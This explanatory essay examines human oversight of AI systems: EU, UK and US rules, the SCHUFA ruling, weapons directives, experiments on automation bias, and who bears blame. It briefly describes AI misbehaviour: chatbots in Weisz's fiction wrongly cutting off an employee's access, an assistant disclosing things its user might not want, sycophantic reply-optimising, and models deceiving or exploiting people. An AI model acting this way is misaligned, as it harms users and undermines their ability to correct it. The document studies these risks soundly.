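The main weakness is that no real people took part. The assistant trained with one simulated user and was tested with the same kind, so it may have learned the habits of a particular language model. The study of beliefs about an agent's intentions found that, in simulations, an agent did best with the human model it had trained with. Self-play agents in Overcooked had a similar problem, which became obvious only when they played with people. A trial with real users would show how much of the improvement remains.

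### Wrong models and intrusive ones

A wrong model of the user can be worse than none, because the agent acts as if it were correct. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) uses short fiction to illustrate possible failures of this kind, though fiction isn't evidence of how often they occur. In one story, an employee asks a personnel chatbot for help with an exception request for a business programme called First Market Leverage (FML). The chatbot passes her to others, each with its own partial record of what she wants. One reads "FML" as a kind of leave and approves her for disability leave. Although she has said she doesn't want leave, the last bot cuts off her computer access and tells her to leave the building within 30 minutes.

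Kelly could neither predict what the bots would do nor redirect them, so neither of Klein's two main requirements was met. A better model of her goal would have prevented the mistake, but so would an effective way for her to say no to the bots.

An agent can also cause trouble when its model of a person is accurate. In a story that Weisz and colleagues present as a happy one, a programmer named Brian asks his assistant to handle his messages while he concentrates. His boss asks whether 35 units of work a week is a lot. The assistant correctly infers that she doesn't understand the unit and explains it, then adds that Brian's team used to complete 60 to 65. She asks whether the whole team is slacking off. Brian might have preferred to explain the drop himself.

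An agent that predicts its user's replies could learn to please the user instead of helping. Zeng's assistant revises its response until it predicts the user will be satisfied, and in mathematics a separate check on the answer guards against this problem. Advice about a quarrel usually has no such check, and the reply most likely to satisfy the user may be sycophantic.

The same abilities also make it easier to exploit people. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a collection of workshop papers, warns that models with better theory of mind could deceive people in more targeted ways, encourage trust they haven't earned or take advantage of psychological weaknesses. Much of this is a forecast, but Nguyen cites research in which language models have already inferred writers' age, gender and education from their text, even after attempts to anonymize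 it.

As a safeguard, Weisz and colleagues imagine letting users ask an agent what it knows about them. This would help with stored notes, because a developer who finds the note "prefers short answers" can correct or delete it. It would help less with what a model infers during a conversation and never writes down. In another study that Nguyen cites, researchers found such information in a model's internal activity, which they used to identify characteristics of the user with about 80% accuracy in real conversations. Accuracy increased as the conversation went on.

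## What does the law require of human overseers, and who is held responsible?

Several laws now require organisations to provide a human overseer who understands an automated system, can tell when it goes wrong and can stop it. They apply mainly where a bad decision can seriously harm someone, for example by denying them a loan or matching their face to a suspect's. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it.

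### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 covers their design. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, states that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supplier must enable overseers to:

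- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The item on automation bias requires very little. The doctors in Pakistan presumably knew that AI could be wrong, but they still did worse when given flawed advice.

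Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

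These duties fall on organisations, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act sets no fine for an employee who approves a bad recommendation, although their employer could discipline or dismiss them.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them notices 60% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 16% get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistake. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work, where a false match could lead to an arrest or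 a deportation, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Ordinary programming is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a developer who approves a coding agent's commands will usually fall outside these rules even then.

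### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

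The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, which is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision.

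The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

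The ruling makes a loan officer's reliance on a score a legal question, and reliance is hard to measure. As with approval prompts, a high rate of agreement does not show whether the officer is checking anything. How the officer responds when something else in the file contradicts the score is better evidence.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR so that a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The UK's data protection regulator was more specific in its 2020 guidance, which said that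 reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against other factors instead of applying it routinely.

The same Act loosened the rules on automated decisions. Organisations can now make most significant decisions without a person, provided they tell those affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A company therefore has less reason to add a token reviewer just to make a decision lawful, but it can still avoid these safeguards if it persuades the regulator that its human review is meaningful.

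The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, though some agencies have similar internal rules. The Department of Homeland Security forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* (2026) reports that a revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including bans on particular uses, where other law permits.

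### Human judgment over weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It does not require a person in the loop. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise this judgment entirely before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and have no way to recall the weapon afterwards.

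An article in War on the Rocks notes that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It argues that talk of a "loop" is misleading because even conventional weapons don't have continuous human oversight. That fairly describes a missile in flight, but a weapon that selects its own target differs from a missile aimed at a known one because the commander who launches it may not know what it will hit.

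The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. According to the Department of Defense's summary, each person who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets.

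The directive's status in 2026 is uncertain. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the military in June to adopt AI faster. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website working from second-hand reports, the order gave the Secretary of Defense until about 3 September to update the directive. The site also claims that an update has been confirmed, but concedes that this could refer to an earlier revision. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version whose wording is certain. Congress may write the directive's central phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included the phrase in a draft defence bill in June.

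The Pentagon's related guidelines for responsible AI call for real-time monitoring, but there is some evidence that not all of its projects follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, and a commander cannot exercise much judgment over a system that nobody monitors. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

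### Green's objection

All these rules depend on a person being able to oversee the system if the law tells them to. The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green disputes that people can in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An official who faces complaints about an algorithm can answer that a person makes the final decision, without anyone having to fix the algorithm.

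The argument depends on the evidence about automation bias and related effects, because it would fail if overseers caught most errors. That evidence is mixed. The Swedish screening trial found that radiologists worked well with imperfect software, but the hospitals had added the software to an existing system of trained specialists and then measured the results in over 100,000 women. Few government offices do anything similar before they buy an algorithm.

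Green proposes that an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and present evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public must then be able to review this case, and the agency may adopt the system only after democratic approval. He calls this institutional oversight, and it moves the burden of proof from the employee overseeing the algorithm to the organisation that wants to use it.

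A high standard of proof could also block a system that would improve on current practice. Officials who decide alone also make mistakes and discriminate, so the evidence should compare the proposed arrangement with the existing one. Approval can also become outdated when the software is updated, because overseers who could catch the old version's errors may miss those of the new one.

The AI Act could eventually require similar evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that a system has a stop button and that staff have attended a course, but testing whether they press the button in time requires planting errors or running a realistic trial.

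### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's own Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests of the assumption. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

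The applicants were 528 real people who had already added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums, and lenders earned more if theirs had repaid more. The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The display also showed how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade.

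| Advice | Gender bias in the choices | Nationality bias in the choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | None detected | Favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

People were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The discriminatory AI still turned their bias towards women into a bias towards men.

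The result casts doubt on whether Article 14's requirements are enough, because these overseers already had much of what it requires. They knew the system's main limitation, could see the reasons for its output, and were free to override it. But they had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which predicted performance more accurately (about 91% against 85%, in tests on the same applicants used to build it). To get fair decisions, an employer would have to avoid rewarding overseers for unfair ones.

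Human oversight seems to have reduced discrimination in the experiment, because people ignored much of the AI's advice, good and bad alike. The experiment had no condition in which the AI decided alone, but the generic AI strongly favoured men, so following it every time would probably have produced a much larger bias. Most people would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did by ignoring advice.

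Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. In their data, these preferences had about the same influence with an AI as without one, so the advice neither removed people's biases nor made them worse.

In interviews with 13 people, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, but a recruiter who is formally allowed to reject a recommendation may never do so if they know their managers prefer the AI's choices.

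### What a person can offer besides catching errors

Human overseers may be worth having even if they are poor at catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing discrimination. Someone who loses a benefit may want a named official who will listen, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. They may reasonably find the decision more legitimate if a person with the power to change it has considered their case.

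People can also provide context by appealing a decision. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and the lender has 100 hours for human review. A reviewer who reads every refusal has six minutes per file, and only one file in ten contains an error. If the reviewer reads only appeals, and half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal but only a tenth of the others do, there are 140 cases, with about 43 minutes for each, and more than a third contain an error. The applicants also explain what they think went wrong, so the reviewer doesn't have to find the error unaided.

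Appeals do nothing for the 50 wrongly refused people who never complain, perhaps because they don't know they can or don't have the time. Appeals also correct one case at a time, so the software may make the same mistake with the next applicant.

This reply answers only part of Green's objection. It is a good reason to keep a responsible person, but not to rely on that person to catch errors nobody has reported. It also holds only if the person can change the outcome, since an applicant has no real appeal to a clerk who may only read out the computer's reasons.

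### The moral crumple zone

The person responsible for overseeing an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

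One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Official investigators named operator error among the causes, although the operators had acted on what the control panel showed.

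Green describes a newer example, in which Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had investigated badly, but blaming only them overlooked the department's decision to give them software that produced false matches and expect them to catch the errors.

The idea of a moral crumple zone explains less when an operator had real power and did not use it. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the Uber test car's crash, although prosecutors' decision to charge the driver and not Uber looks like a moral crumple zone. Blaming the driver need not reduce Uber's responsibility. The driver could deserve blame for looking away, and the company for relying on a single person to keep watching.

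### What would make blame fair

Blaming an overseer is fair only if they had a reasonable chance to prevent the harm. A loan officer reviewing automated refusals, for example, needs the authority to overturn them and the time, information and competence to judge them.

- Authority means that the officer can reverse a refusal without a manager's permission, and will not lose a bonus for disagreeing with the software too often.
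- Time means enough of it to check the file. An officer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.
- Information includes the evidence behind the score, the kinds of applicant it tends to misjudge, and anything relevant that it leaves out.
- Competence means that the officer knows how to assess a borrower without the score, and does so often enough to stay good at it.

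Articles 14 and 26 include three of these in some form. They don't mention time, unless it counts as part of the "necessary support", and they don't limit how many decisions one person may oversee. An employer could therefore appoint a trained officer with full authority and still set a workload that makes careful review impossible.

Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether another qualified person would probably have made the same mistake in the same position. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the professional testers approved a dangerous command, so it would be hard to single out any one of them for blame. The test can be too lenient, because it also excuses a bad habit that everyone shares. It is most useful for showing when punishing one person will not prevent the next failure.

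If an overseer lacked one of the four conditions, responsibility should move towards whoever could have supplied it. Passi and Singh similarly argue that the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them should share responsibility for oversight with users. The builder decides what the overseer can see and how quickly the system stops, and the employer sets the workload and the training. An officer who had all four conditions and approved the refusal without opening the file would have a much weaker excuse.
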